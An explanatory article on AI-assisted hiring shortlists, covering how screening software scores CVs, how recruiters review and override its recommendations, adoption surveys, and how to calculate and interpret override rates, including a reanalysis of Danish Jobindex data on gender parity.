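# AI-assisted hiring shortlists and how recruiters override them

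## How AI shortlists are made and reviewed

An AI-assisted shortlist is the group of applicants that an employer passes to the next hiring stage after software has scored or ranked them. The software gives a recommendation for each candidate and job, which may be a score, a rank, or a label that means "advance" or "reject". A recruiter then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Employers point to the recruiter's review when applicants or regulators ask who made the decision, so it matters what the recruiter actually does.

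*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), a study based on interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. Suppose a haulage company needs a lorry driver. A hiring manager sets out the job's duties and requirements. The recruiter then sources candidates, either by advertising or by approaching drivers directly. When a driver answers the advert, his application goes into the applicant tracking system (ATS), the database in which the employer keeps its vacancies and applications. At screening, a person or a program compares his application with the requirements. If he passes, he is interviewed, and the hiring manager may then make him an offer. Software can play a part at every stage, but it mainly makes recommendations about named candidates, which a recruiter can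 disagree with, at screening.

### How the software scores an application

Before the system can compare the driver's CV with the job, it has to convert the CV to text and sort the text into fields. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts the job description into role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains. The system sorts CVs into nearly the same fields and translates them into English where necessary, so the French job title "Conducteur PL" becomes "heavy goods vehicle driver". The parser drops salary, dates and soft skills from the job description, so even if the haulier mainly wants someone who stays calm with customers, that doesn't affect the match.

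Extraction also makes mistakes. The recruiting data behind *ConFit v3* (2026), a research system for matching CVs to jobs, went through optical character recognition, and people then corrected some fields by hand. Data extracted for a live vacancy may not be corrected, and a licence the parser misses looks the same as one the driver does not have.

The crudest form of comparison is the knockout question. The application form asks whether the applicant holds a valid lorry licence, and a "no" ends the matter. A person wrote the rule, anyone can read it, and the same answer always gives the same result. Keyword screening is also rule-based. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) writes it as a threshold: if $K_j$ is the set of keywords the job requires and $K_c$ the set of terms in the CV, the candidate advances when

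$$|K_c \cap K_j| \ge \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of matches the employer demands. Say the haulier lists four terms and asks for three. A driver whose CV contains two of them word for word, and describes the other two in different words, is out.

Learned matching models exist to catch that driver. An embedding model, which has learned from large amounts of text which expressions mean similar things, converts the CV and the job description into two lists of numbers, $v_c$ and $v_j$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

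$$s(c,j) = \frac{v_c \cdot v_j}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the embeddings of the two texts point in nearly the same direction, even if the wording differs. The drawback is that there is no written rule for a rejected driver or a recruiter to look up. Many systems mix the methods. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a scorer by Khelkhal and Lanasri that extracts years of experience with hand-written heuristics, compares skills using embeddings, and combines the results into one weighted score.

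In language-model screening, the developer puts the CV and the job description into a prompt and asks a general-purpose model to assess the match. *MLAR* (2025) has Google's Gemini score each pair from 0 to 100. *ConFit v3* gives its model several CVs at once, tells it to act as an expert technical recruiter, and asks it to rank them from best match to worst. Such models cope well with untidy text and can explain their reasons in plain sentences, but they can also react to things that should not matter. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small open models on CVs whose presentation changed while the candidate's competence stayed the same. The best of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.781 on validity, a measure of how well a screener recovers the intended order of competence. But higher validity did not guarantee a stable decision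 when only the presentation changed. Two simple keyword methods changed their decisions in only 4% and 5.2% of cases, though this stability does not make them good screeners. All the models tested are small and about two years old or more, so the figures may not apply to a screener built on a current commercial model.

Whichever method produces the raw scores, somebody has to turn them into recommendations. Either somebody sets a cutoff, the score or rank below which the employer rejects candidates or in practice never opens their applications, or the vendor translates the scores into labels. Unlike a score, a candidate's rank depends on who else applied, so the same CV can rank fifth for one vacancy and sixtieth for the next.

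Employers have some control over how commercial products assess candidates. Greenhouse, which sells an ATS, has the hiring team choose and weight criteria before it sees any results, and records which settings were active when each candidate was categorized. Workday, a larger vendor of HR software, gives more weight to applications that show the skills the recruiter marked as required. In an August 2026 release note, Workday describes a rollout in which new vacancies get an improved grading algorithm while vacancies opened before the switch keep the old one. Two drivers with identical CVs could therefore get different grades for the same kind of job, even within one company.

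### What the recruiter sees, and what counts as an override

An override is a recorded human decision that differs from the software's recommendation. The recruiter may advance a candidate the software rated poorly or reject one it rated highly. How easy it is to make an override, and to recognise it afterwards, depends on the software's display.

Many systems show recruiters a sorted list of candidates. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in 2020. One manager, who had 41 completed assessments to review, read them in order of predicted score and chose his cutoff based on their number and the spread of scores. A consultant thought nobody should use such scores as a hard threshold, while an analyst reported that the bottom tier rarely got a review. In a sorted list, a recruiter overrides the ranking by choosing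 a candidate below the cutoff and leaving out one above it, such as taking number 38 but not number 6. If nobody has set a cutoff, the list contains no recommendation to reject anyone, and an auditor has to guess the cutoff from where the recruiter stopped reading.

Other systems put a label beside each name. Workday's labels run from "Strong" through "Good" and "Fair" to "Low". Greenhouse uses "Strong", "Good", "Partial" and "Limited match", and orders candidates within each group by the date they applied. Rejecting a strong match or advancing a limited one is plainly an override. It is unclear whether rejecting a partial match is an override unless the employer wrote down beforehand which labels mean "advance". According to Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide*, the tool never rejects or advances anyone automatically, and candidates it cannot score go to manual review. Those candidates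 have no recommendation for a recruiter to override.

Recruiters have the least to work with when the software removes the candidates it rejected from the list they see. Jobvite's *Talent Fit* labels matching candidates and also offers a filter that shows only the matches, so a recruiter can switch to such a list with one click. She can still override the software by turning down somebody on the filtered list, but to override a rejection she has to open the list of rejected candidates and pull someone out. Surati and colleagues spoke to a recruiter whose AI agent approved about 15% of applicants, and who said she could "almost blindly" move those applicants on to interview. She still felt in control because she was the one responsible. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check whom her filter had removed.

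Two habits can distort the review in opposite directions. One is automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview, where four of the five were equally qualified. Without advice, participants picked white and non-white men at equal rates. When simulated AI advice favoured only one race, their choices followed it around 90% of the time, although nothing in the CVs justified the preference. The participants came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters. The recruiter with the 15% is a less clear case of automation bias, since she may never have looked at any evidence that the bot was wrong.

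Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's recommendation because a machine made it. One technical recruiter in the study by Li and colleagues used LinkedIn Recruiter and ZipRecruiter every day, but reordered the results and ran her own keyword searches to "skirt the AI functionality". She was very confident in her own searching and liked the more personal contact it gave her. She also complained that the software had recommended a candidate as a great match for a Python job when Python had never been his main work. Because that objection was about the candidate's experience, her behaviour is probably part aversion and part justified distrust, and the two would look the same in a log of her decisions.

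### How many employers do this

Employers adopt screening software mostly because they receive so many applications. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* cites Greenhouse data showing an average of about 242 applications per job opening in 2025, nearly triple the 2017 figure. At three minutes each, reading them would take about twelve hours. The cybersecurity company Huntress gets between 600 and over 2,000 per role. LinkedIn, which also sells recruiting tools, has given two different counts of the applications on its platform. In June, Jackson (2025) reported 11,000 a minute in *Job Seekers*, and in October, Caldwell (2025) reported nearly 9,500 a minute in *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say*. Both reports give annual growth of about 45%, so the growth rate seems safer to cite than either count.

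Figures for adoption vary far more, and most come from companies that sell products to employers or job seekers. SHRM, a professional body for HR staff, surveyed its own research panel. *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, from the vendor Survale, covers employers that take part in Survale's benchmark of candidate experience. The *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) is from Hirevue, which sells video interviews and assessments. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) and MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) are from companies that sell CV-building tools to job seekers, who have reason to buy help if they fear AI hiring software.

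| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | HR professionals, December 2025 | AI in recruiting, for any task | 27% |
| Survale | North American employers, 2025 | AI to screen, match or rank applications | 39% |
| Hirevue | Over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide, 2026 | AI for CV screening | 43% |
| Resume Genius | 1,000 US hiring managers, 2026 | AI to screen or rank applications | 35% |
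| MyPerfectResume | 1,000 US HR staff involved in hiring, March 2026 | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |

The lowest figure in the table, 27%, also covers the widest range of uses. SHRM's *AI in HR 2026* (2026) lists writing job adverts and scheduling interviews among the common ones, so the share that screens with AI should be smaller still. (SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in the text of its survey report and 1,722 in the methods.) Survale found AI screening at 46% of North American employers with 2,500 or more staff and at 20% of smaller ones. Its figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa is 19%. Official statistics give some check on claims about Europe, as European Data Portal's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts the share of enterprises using AI for any purpose at 20.0% in 2025.

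Roughly a fifth to two-fifths of North American employers seem to use AI for screening, and the share is higher among large firms. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats, with the word "allegedly", the claim that roughly 90% of employers filter and rank candidates this way, but these surveys don't support it. The nearest figure is 87%, from Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), a later survey of 1,500 hiring managers, and it covers AI use in any part of hiring.

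Surveys disagree on how many employers let AI reject applicants before a person has looked at them. Resume Genius found that 19% of hiring managers use AI to screen out applications before human review, and that 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited review. MyPerfectResume found that 65% have AI that rejects applicants before a person sees them. Both companies surveyed 1,000 US respondents through the panel firm Pollfish and published their results in the same year. The wording probably explains much of the gap. In the Resume Genius survey, a separate 37% said they let the ATS screen out applications on criteria they set themselves, and a respondent could easily count a knockout question as "AI" on one form and not on the other. Wilson cites another survey, without naming it, in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject anyone without human review.

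All of these are employers' descriptions of themselves. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), went further and questioned employers about how they used their tools. The ICO had no product to sell, but its sample was small, at over 30 employers. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that they came forward voluntarily. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, a phrase with a legal definition. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, most of these employers believed they were using decision support, when in practice the tools were making the decisions.

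If employers can be wrong about what happens in their own offices, surveying them cannot establish whether a human reviews the AI's shortlist. An approval in the applicant tracking system (ATS) cannot establish it either, because the record is the same whether the recruiter read every CV and agreed with the software or clicked through the list in a minute.

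## Finding where the software shapes the decision before review

An override log covers only recommendations that somebody could have rejected. Before any recommendation exists, software may have drafted the job requirements or picked out people to approach. Later, it may write the interview questions and summarise the answers. Anyone judging a review should therefore start by listing every point where software affects which applicants the employer considers.

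Surati and colleagues describe these points in detail, drawing on 22 interviews of about an hour each, held between September and December 2025 with people from eight industry sectors. They recruited 19 of the participants by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, all in the United States and all users of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text) in hiring. One more was a professional acquaintance and two came through referrals. Only 3.4% of the people messaged took part, which leaves plenty of room for self-selection, and by design the study excluded recruiters who refuse to use AI. The researchers didn't observe anyone at work, so they depended on what participants remembered and chose to tell them, and three participants held back details because of company policy. The interviewers did ask people to reconstruct their most recent hire, which helps because it is harder to speak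 in generalities about a particular vacancy. The interviews are good evidence that the practices below exist, but not of how common they are.

### What recruiters said and what they did

Recruiters overwhelmingly said they were in control. One director of recruitment, with 27 years' experience, said his organisation did not use AI for any "real decisions" in hiring. Yet his team has Gemini transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager, sort it into themes, and generate the interview questions and the rubrics for scoring candidates. He said they "don't have to do too much beyond that".

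He also described how this went wrong when his team used an AI-generated rubric without checking it. The seventh item should not have been there, and the candidate rankings suffered. Only afterwards did his colleagues wonder whether they should have asked candidates about it. A careful second reviewer using the same rubric would also have scored everyone on that item. An override log would not have shown the problem, because the error was in the standard the reviewers were applying.

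The recruiter who advanced her AI agent's 15% "almost blindly" also felt in control because the bot would only do what she told it to do. That gave her control over the settings, but in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on UK employers, the ICO does not count configuration as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before there is a candidate to decide about.

The same chapter describes a case in which a manager can open every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. So some applicants for a job can get a real review while others get a token one, and an inventory that lists only "manager reviews scores" would miss the difference.

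### Criteria, interviews and summaries

Another director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that AI finds patterns among the people his team has been talking to and uses them to build an "ideal profile". A job description and an interview plan then follow from it. Any error in the profile carries over into every later comparison.

*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen employers on an online labour market were offered an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but their posts were more generic and less informative. The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, which may partly explain why they did not lead to more matches. Where software scores CVs against the job description, a vague description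 probably also makes it harder for the software to tell candidates apart.

At the interview stage, software can change the outcome without recommending anybody. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews, along with a standardised test, and made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews still increased job offers by 12%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, adds that more people in the AI group started work and that short-term retention improved, so the software's influence seems to have been good here. An override log would not show that influence, because the recruiters had no recommendation to override. Asking the recruiters in advance would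 not have revealed it either, since most of those surveyed at the firm predicted that AI would do worse than humans or no better, according to Chicago Booth.

Software can shape a hiring decision by summarising the candidate's interview. One talent acquisition specialist in the interview study has an AI notetaker summarise each candidate's answers and puts the result in the file for the hiring manager. The transcript is available too, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. The recruiter with the AI agent tells a bot which part of a candidate's experience to summarise and copies the output into the scorecard. In both cases the hiring manager may be assessing the software's account of an interview without seeing what it left out.

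A summary can also be accurate and still slanted. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) analysed nearly one million summaries of synthetic CVs, written by four language models, with names changed to signal different races and genders. The factual content stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes of the distribution and especially in open-source models. A recruiter who checked such a summary against the CV might find nothing false. A language model made the hiring decisions in this study, so it is unclear how much the wording would sway a human manager.

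### Skill, suspicion and time

A recruiter who can't assess a CV unaided has little basis for overriding a score. Several participants in the study by Surati and colleagues described losing skill, or at least the will to use it. A chief executive said that reading CVs by hand is "like you're reading a book". A recruiter who has ChatGPT write screening questions about technologies she doesn't know felt that she was "just reading from a prompter". Another, one year into the work, couldn't think of anything she shouldn't use ChatGPT for when asked, but was trying to depend on it less in case she lost access.

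The researchers call this deskilling, but they didn't test anyone's skill before and after. A recruiter who has been in the job for only a year may never have learned the skill. An employer would need to know whether a recruiter lost the skill or never had it, because an experienced recruiter may only need practice, whereas a new one needs teaching.

Some participants learned from the software. The recruiter with the prompter also pastes in job descriptions and asks for an explanation in layman's terms, which helps her talk to specialists who would otherwise hang up on her. A participant at another firm used ChatGPT to learn how to write Excel lookups and can now do them herself.

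In another case, AI seems to have corrected a bias. The chief executive was against hiring an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. ChatGPT put the applicant on the shortlist, the take-home assessments were very good, and the chief executive hired her. She concluded that ChatGPT was "not biased", though one hire is weak evidence for that. Still, the recommendation appears to have led her to reconsider, and she had the assessments to go on. In a log, her decision would count as plain agreement with the recommendation.

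By contrast, distrust of polished applications pushes recruiters towards overriding the software. Participants believed that applicants use AI to mirror the job description, and some had begun to treat a perfect match as a warning sign. One saw bold type as a "yellow flag". Because they no longer trusted the documents, several relied on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit the company culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias. A recruiter who rejects a top-scoring candidate because the CV looks too good has overridden the software, and this may look like independent judgement even when the only evidence was the formatting.

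The suspicion may also be misplaced. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Applicants who got algorithmic help with the writing in their CVs were hired 8% more often, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. The paper's explanation is that better writing makes it easier for employers to see what applicants can do. But the working paper dates from 2023, and help with writing is milder than having a chatbot rebuild a CV around each advert, so recruiters may have better grounds for suspicion now.

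Participants in the interview study disagreed about how much time AI saved. One claimed it saved "60% of your day", while others complained about the time they spent writing prompts or working out whether an applicant was a real person. Surati and colleagues conclude that the gains were marginal, which fits what participants said about results better than what some of them said about individual tasks. The recruiter with the prompter knew of nobody whose placement numbers had "gone through the roof", and she also blamed AI-polished CVs for high staff turnover. She is quoted throughout the paper, so some of its broader conclusions rely heavily on her account.

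SHRM found a similar split in its much larger survey, although the questions covered HR work in general. About 87% of respondents said AI had improved efficiency at least slightly, but half said it had not improved their decision-making, and 56% said they don't formally measure the success of their AI investments.

### Making the inventory

The hiring products that Surati and colleagues examined have AI functions for job design, sourcing, screening and interviewing, but none for making the final offer. Those four stages are a reasonable starting list for the inventory. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter adds tools that are easy to forget, including psychometric assessments, AI-powered behaviour games and "kill questions", its name for knockout questions. Kill questions belong in the inventory because they remove candidates, even though the ICO does not regard their outcomes as decisions, since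 the software only enforces a fixed rule. The inventory should cover four questions for each stage.

*What does the software produce?* Asking for documents works better than asking recruiters whether AI makes decisions, because the director with the Gemini rubrics would have said no. One way is to collect everything that went into a recently filled vacancy, from the notes of the first conversation with the hiring manager to the interview scorecards, and ask who or what wrote each item. Recruiters also need to be asked specifically about general chatbots, because 14 of the 22 participants are listed as using ChatGPT, and what a recruiter types into a chatbot may not appear anywhere in the applicant tracking system.

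*Who can change it?* The answer should be a named role with the necessary permissions. A recruiter can usually edit a summary but can't alter the model that grades applications. She also may not be free to stop using the tool. One participant's employer, for example, had set a corporate goal for the following year of using AI to be more productive.

To find out whether recruiters change the software's drafts, an employer can compare them with the versions recruiters used for the last ten or twenty vacancies, and check whether anybody opened the interview transcripts. If the two versions are always identical, either the drafts are excellent or nobody reads them. One way to tell is to ask the hiring manager for her requirements before she sees the draft. Some errors will get through even when people make corrections. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes experiments by Takano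 in which human checkpoints reduced unsupported content in CVs but did not remove every subtle error.

A useful record of a change shows the old version, the new version, who made the change and when. Many records keep only the final text, so an auditor can't tell a requirement the manager insisted on from one the software added on its own.

Suppose the haulage company advertises for another lorry driver and 180 people apply. The depot manager has asked the recruiter for someone with a valid licence who stays calm with customers. The entries below are invented.

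| Stage | What the software produces | Who can change it | Does anyone? | Trace of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job design | Criteria and advert, from a chatbot | Recruiter, depot manager | No | None: only the final text is on file |
| Sourcing | List of drivers to invite | Recruiter | Yes, she drops a few names | None |
| Screening: licence question | Rejection of 30 applicants | System administrator | Not this year | Settings history |
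| Screening: grade | A label for each of the other 150 | Recruiter can override it | Yes, five times | Override log |
| Interview: questions | Questions and scoring rubric | Recruiter, depot manager | Two questions reworded | Final version only |
| Interview: summary | One page per candidate | Recruiter | No, and nobody opens the transcripts | Edit history, empty |
| Offer | Nothing | – | – | – |

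Now suppose the chatbot added a requirement of its own, two years' experience with refrigerated loads. It sounds plausible, and nobody removes it. The grading software marks down 60 of the 150 remaining drivers for lacking it. The recruiter opens some of their CVs, sees that the experience is missing, and agrees with the grade. She has read the CVs correctly, but the company has still lost drivers the depot manager would have liked to meet. None of the five overrides in the log concerns refrigerated loads.

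Correcting this could take up to 60 overrides at the screening stage but only one deletion at the job design stage, provided that somebody shows the depot manager the criteria and asks her to delete any she didn't request. The employer should therefore deal first with the rows where the software's output affects many applicants, nobody changes it, and a change would leave no trace. For this vacancy, that means starting with the criteria, even though the grade is what people would call AI screening.

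The inventory also needs a date. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) reports on a workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers, where the specialists said that recruiters often go back to the business to amend a specification and refine their criteria as they speak to candidates. If the haulier drops the refrigerated loads in the second week, the drivers who applied in the first week keep their low grades until somebody reruns the grading.

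## Counting overrides in recruiting records

In the haulage company's last vacancy, the recruiter overrode five of the software's 150 grades, which is about 3%. If she opened only 50 of those applications, the same five overrides are 10% of what she looked at. An override rate is a fraction:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{overrides}}{\text{recommendations a person reviewed}}$$

The applicant tracking system usually makes it easy to count overrides, the numerator of the override rate. The denominator is harder to count because the system stores an outcome for every applicant, including those whose applications nobody opened.

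### One vacancy, several rates

Suppose the company advertises again and 400 drivers apply. The cutoff is at rank 40, so the software recommends advancing 40 drivers and rejecting the other 360. The recruiter opens all 40 recommended applications, advances 36 and rejects 4. She then opens 20 applications from below the cutoff and advances 2.

| Recommendation | Applicants | Opened | Advanced | Rejected after opening | Never opened |
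|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 360 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 340 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 38 | 22 | 340 |

That makes six overrides, and the company could report any of these rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended candidates | 4 / 40 | 10% |
| Opened applications | 6 / 60 | 10% |
| All applicants | 6 / 400 | 1.5% |

The rate over recommended candidates measures how often the recruiter turned down someone the software had recommended. It excludes the two drivers she advanced from below the cutoff. The rate over opened applications should be called the "override rate" because it counts overrides in both directions, and only for recommendations she had a chance to judge.

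The rate over all applicants is misleading because it counts 394 of the 400 outcomes as agreement, including 340 drivers whom the cutoff rejected without anyone opening their applications. The recruiter neither agreed nor disagreed with those rejections. A vendor could still use this rate to advertise that recruiters agree with its software 98.5% of the time.

If she had read everything, she might have advanced none of the 340 or all of them, so the rate over all applicants could have been anywhere between 1.5% and 86.5%. She advanced 2 of the 20 she opened, but scaling that up to about 34 of the 340 is valid only if she picked the 20 at random. If she read on from rank 41 to rank 60, the remaining drivers were probably weaker matches, at least by the software's criteria. Even a random 20 would give a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32% for the share of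 the 340 she would have advanced.

The company also has to decide what counts as reviewing a recommended application. Suppose the recruiter had opened only 25 of the 40, including the four she rejected, and had advanced the other 15 based only on the label. If only opened applications count as reviewed, the denominator falls from 60 to 45 and the override rate rises to 13%, even though she reviewed fewer applications.

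Requiring a decision on every case doesn't solve this. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups, and clerks could accept or refuse each result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the scheme, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. But clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, so the override rate may have been higher among the cases they did consider carefully.

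For these reasons an override rate should come with a second figure, the share of recommendations that somebody reviewed. Research on automated interviews has a similar convention. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tests systems that can recommend advancing a candidate, recommend against it, or defer. Its disagreement rate leaves the deferred cases out of the denominator. Because each system defers on different cases, the paper reads disagreement together with coverage, the share of cases in which the system made a recommendation at all. (The disagreement there is with an AI-assisted reference decision, and no recruiter is involved.)

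For the lorry drivers, coverage, the share of applications the recruiter opened, would be 15% (60 of 400). This figure is better reported separately above and below the cutoff, because she opened all of the applications above it and 5.6% of those below, a difference that the identical 10% rates do not show.

### Promotions, demotions and ignored lists

An override is a promotion when the recruiter advances a candidate the software would have rejected, and a demotion when she rejects one it recommended. The recruiter in the example demoted 4 of the 40 recommended candidates. She opened 20 of the 360 applications below the cutoff and promoted 2, which is 10% of those she opened and 0.6% of all 360.

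An employer should report promotions and demotions separately, because a recruiter has to take the extra step of looking below the software's cutoff to promote someone. If a recruiter's 10% override rate consists of six demotions and no promotions, her review has done nothing for anyone the software wrongly rejected.

Demotions also need a recorded reason. If the depot manager has time for only 20 interviews, the recruiter has to reject at least half of the 40 recommended drivers, even if she agrees with every recommendation. Her demotion rate would then be at least 50%. If the number of places is fixed and the software recommends exactly that many people, each promotion forces a demotion, so one disagreement counts as two overrides.

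Sometimes a recruiter ignores the list and finds her own candidates. Say the company has ten vacancies. In nine of them the recruiter makes 6 overrides in 60 opened applications. In the tenth she never looks at the list of 40 people and advances none of them. Counting those 40 as demotions raises the total from 54 overrides in 540 to 94 in 580, and the rate from 10% to 16%, even though she hasn't judged any of them. It is clearer to leave the tenth vacancy out of the override rate and report separately that she skipped one list in ten.

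### The Jobindex log

A real log can contain many skipped lists. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Kaya works at Jobindex, and only Kaya of the two had access to the data.

When a Jobindex recruiter takes a job from the queue, the system shows her 100 candidates whom a matching model has picked from a database of over 180,000 CVs. She can assess some or all of them before searching the database herself, or skip the list and just search. Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per job, none of whom have applied yet. In one of its services, Jobindex contacts candidates in the employer's name and advertises that this brings extra clicks on "Apply". A candidate the recruiter leaves out loses an invitation, which is less serious than having an application rejected.

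The log covers 27 months from April 2023. Kaya and Bogers removed jobs that several recruiters had worked on, which left 58,765. Recruiters skipped the recommendations for 21,695 of these jobs (37%) and checked them for 37,070 (63%).

The 37% measures how often recruiters ignored the tool. It doesn't show that they disagreed with it about candidates, because a recruiter who skips the list out of habit has formed no opinion of the 100 people on it. Recruiters decided job by job whether to use the tool, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. Another paper by Kaya and Bogers, on 41,390 Jobindex jobs, found that ingrained habits and a lack of trust in AI held back adoption at first, according to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen.

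An override rate for individual candidates is harder to get from this log. Recruiters contacted about 23 people per job on average. Even a recruiter who took all 23 from the AI's list of 100 would leave 77 uncontacted, and counting those as demotions would measure Jobindex's quota. Kaya and Bogers therefore shorten the AI's list to the number of people the recruiter contacted. If a recruiter contacted 21, they take the AI's top 21, the people the software would have contacted on its own. An employer could compare the two lists name by name and count the differences. Kaya and Bogers were studying gender bias, so they compared the proportions of women and men.

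They did this for three sets of candidates. The recruiter saw the short entries of the *viewed* candidates, either in the recommendations or in her own search results. She opened the fuller details of the *clicked* candidates and approached the *contacted* candidates about the job. On average, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job and clicked on 24. The medians are 16 clicked and 21 contacted, which suggests that recruiters often contacted people on the basis of the short entry alone. An auditor who counted only clicks as review would leave those people out of the denominator, even though the recruiter had made a decision about them.

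For each set, Kaya and Bogers calculated a parity ratio every month:

$$\text{parity ratio} = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man})}$$

The probabilities are shares of all the CVs online that month. If recruiters contacted 8 of every 1,000 women and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity, and anything lower means women are under-represented. The table gives the means over the 27 months.

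| Candidates | AI alone, all jobs | Recruiters alone, list skipped | Both together, list checked | Of these: from the AI's list | Of these: from later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top candidates | 0.699 | – | 0.710 | – | – |
| Viewed | – | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Clicked | – | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | – | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

Women were under-represented in every set, most of all in what the AI produced. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from a period when recruiters still saw names and photos. In each column with a recruiter, the ratio rises from viewed to clicked to contacted, which they attribute to closer scrutiny. That may be right, but they measured only how far each candidate got, not scrutiny itself. Jobindex now hides names, photos and gender in the search results, so recruiters may have had little chance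 to aim for a balance at that stage. Alternatively, the women in the results may have been better matches for the jobs.

The most convincing comparison uses only the jobs where recruiters checked the list. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791. The jobs and the 100 candidates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whom the recruiters picked.

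The means also give a rough idea of how much recruiters relied on the list. The combined ratio, 0.854, is a weighted average of the ratios for later search (0.876) and the AI's list (0.791). It lies about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so about a quarter of the contacts in these jobs probably came from the list, or around 6 people in a job with 23 contacts. Most people on the shortlist seem to have come from the recruiter's own searches, so "checked" does not mean that the software chose the shortlist.

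The boundary between list and search is a little blurred. *From queries to candidates*, an analysis of nearly 18,000 search tasks at a large Scandinavian job portal, found that recruiters usually submit several queries in a session, and that a session can last for hours. A recruiter might pass over somebody in the recommendations and contact the same person an hour later after finding them in a search. Before counting, the analyst has to set a rule for whether that is agreement, a change of mind or a new find.

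### What the Jobindex figures can support

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* contains an error that affects its main result. It reports that combined recruiting was closer to parity than recruiters alone by 0.063, with a p-value below 0.05. But the means are 0.854 for combined recruiting and 0.813 for recruiters alone, a difference of 0.041. The 0.063 is the difference between contacts found by later search (0.876) and contacts by recruiters alone, and the paper also reports it for that comparison, with a p-value below 0.01. It was probably copied into the wrong place. Kaya and Bogers compared the sets month by month, but that can't explain the discrepancy, because the average of the monthly differences equals the difference between the averages. The correct figure for the gap between combined and human-only recruiting is therefore 0.041. It is unclear which gap the p-value below 0.05 belongs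 to, so it is safer not to call the 0.041 statistically significant.

A bigger problem is that recruiters chose when to use the list. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge this and call their design quasi-experimental, but they still conclude that looking at the recommendations had a beneficial effect on later searches. The AI's lists give a reason to doubt this. The full lists of 100 had a mean ratio of 0.642 across all jobs and 0.659 in the jobs where recruiters checked them, which implies roughly 0.61 in the jobs where they didn't. The same model made all these lists before any recruiter started work, so the two groups of jobs already differed by about 0.05. The same calculation for the AI's top candidates only gives a difference of about 0.03. The recruiters' contacts differed by 0.041. The choice of jobs could account for all of that gap and for much of the 0.063.

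The parity ratio depends on which jobs are being filled because it compares the contacted candidates with everyone in the database. In a month with many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses, recruiters would contact more men than women even if they treated all the qualified candidates alike. The mix of jobs probably doesn't fully explain the low ratios, though. Kaya and Bogers also compared contacted candidates with the CVs in the same job category, and women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, but 1.39 for executive management. They did not split these categories by whether the recruiter had checked the list, which would be the most useful comparison.

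The time recruiters had may also have differed between the two groups, since Jobindex tells them to spend less time per job in busy periods.

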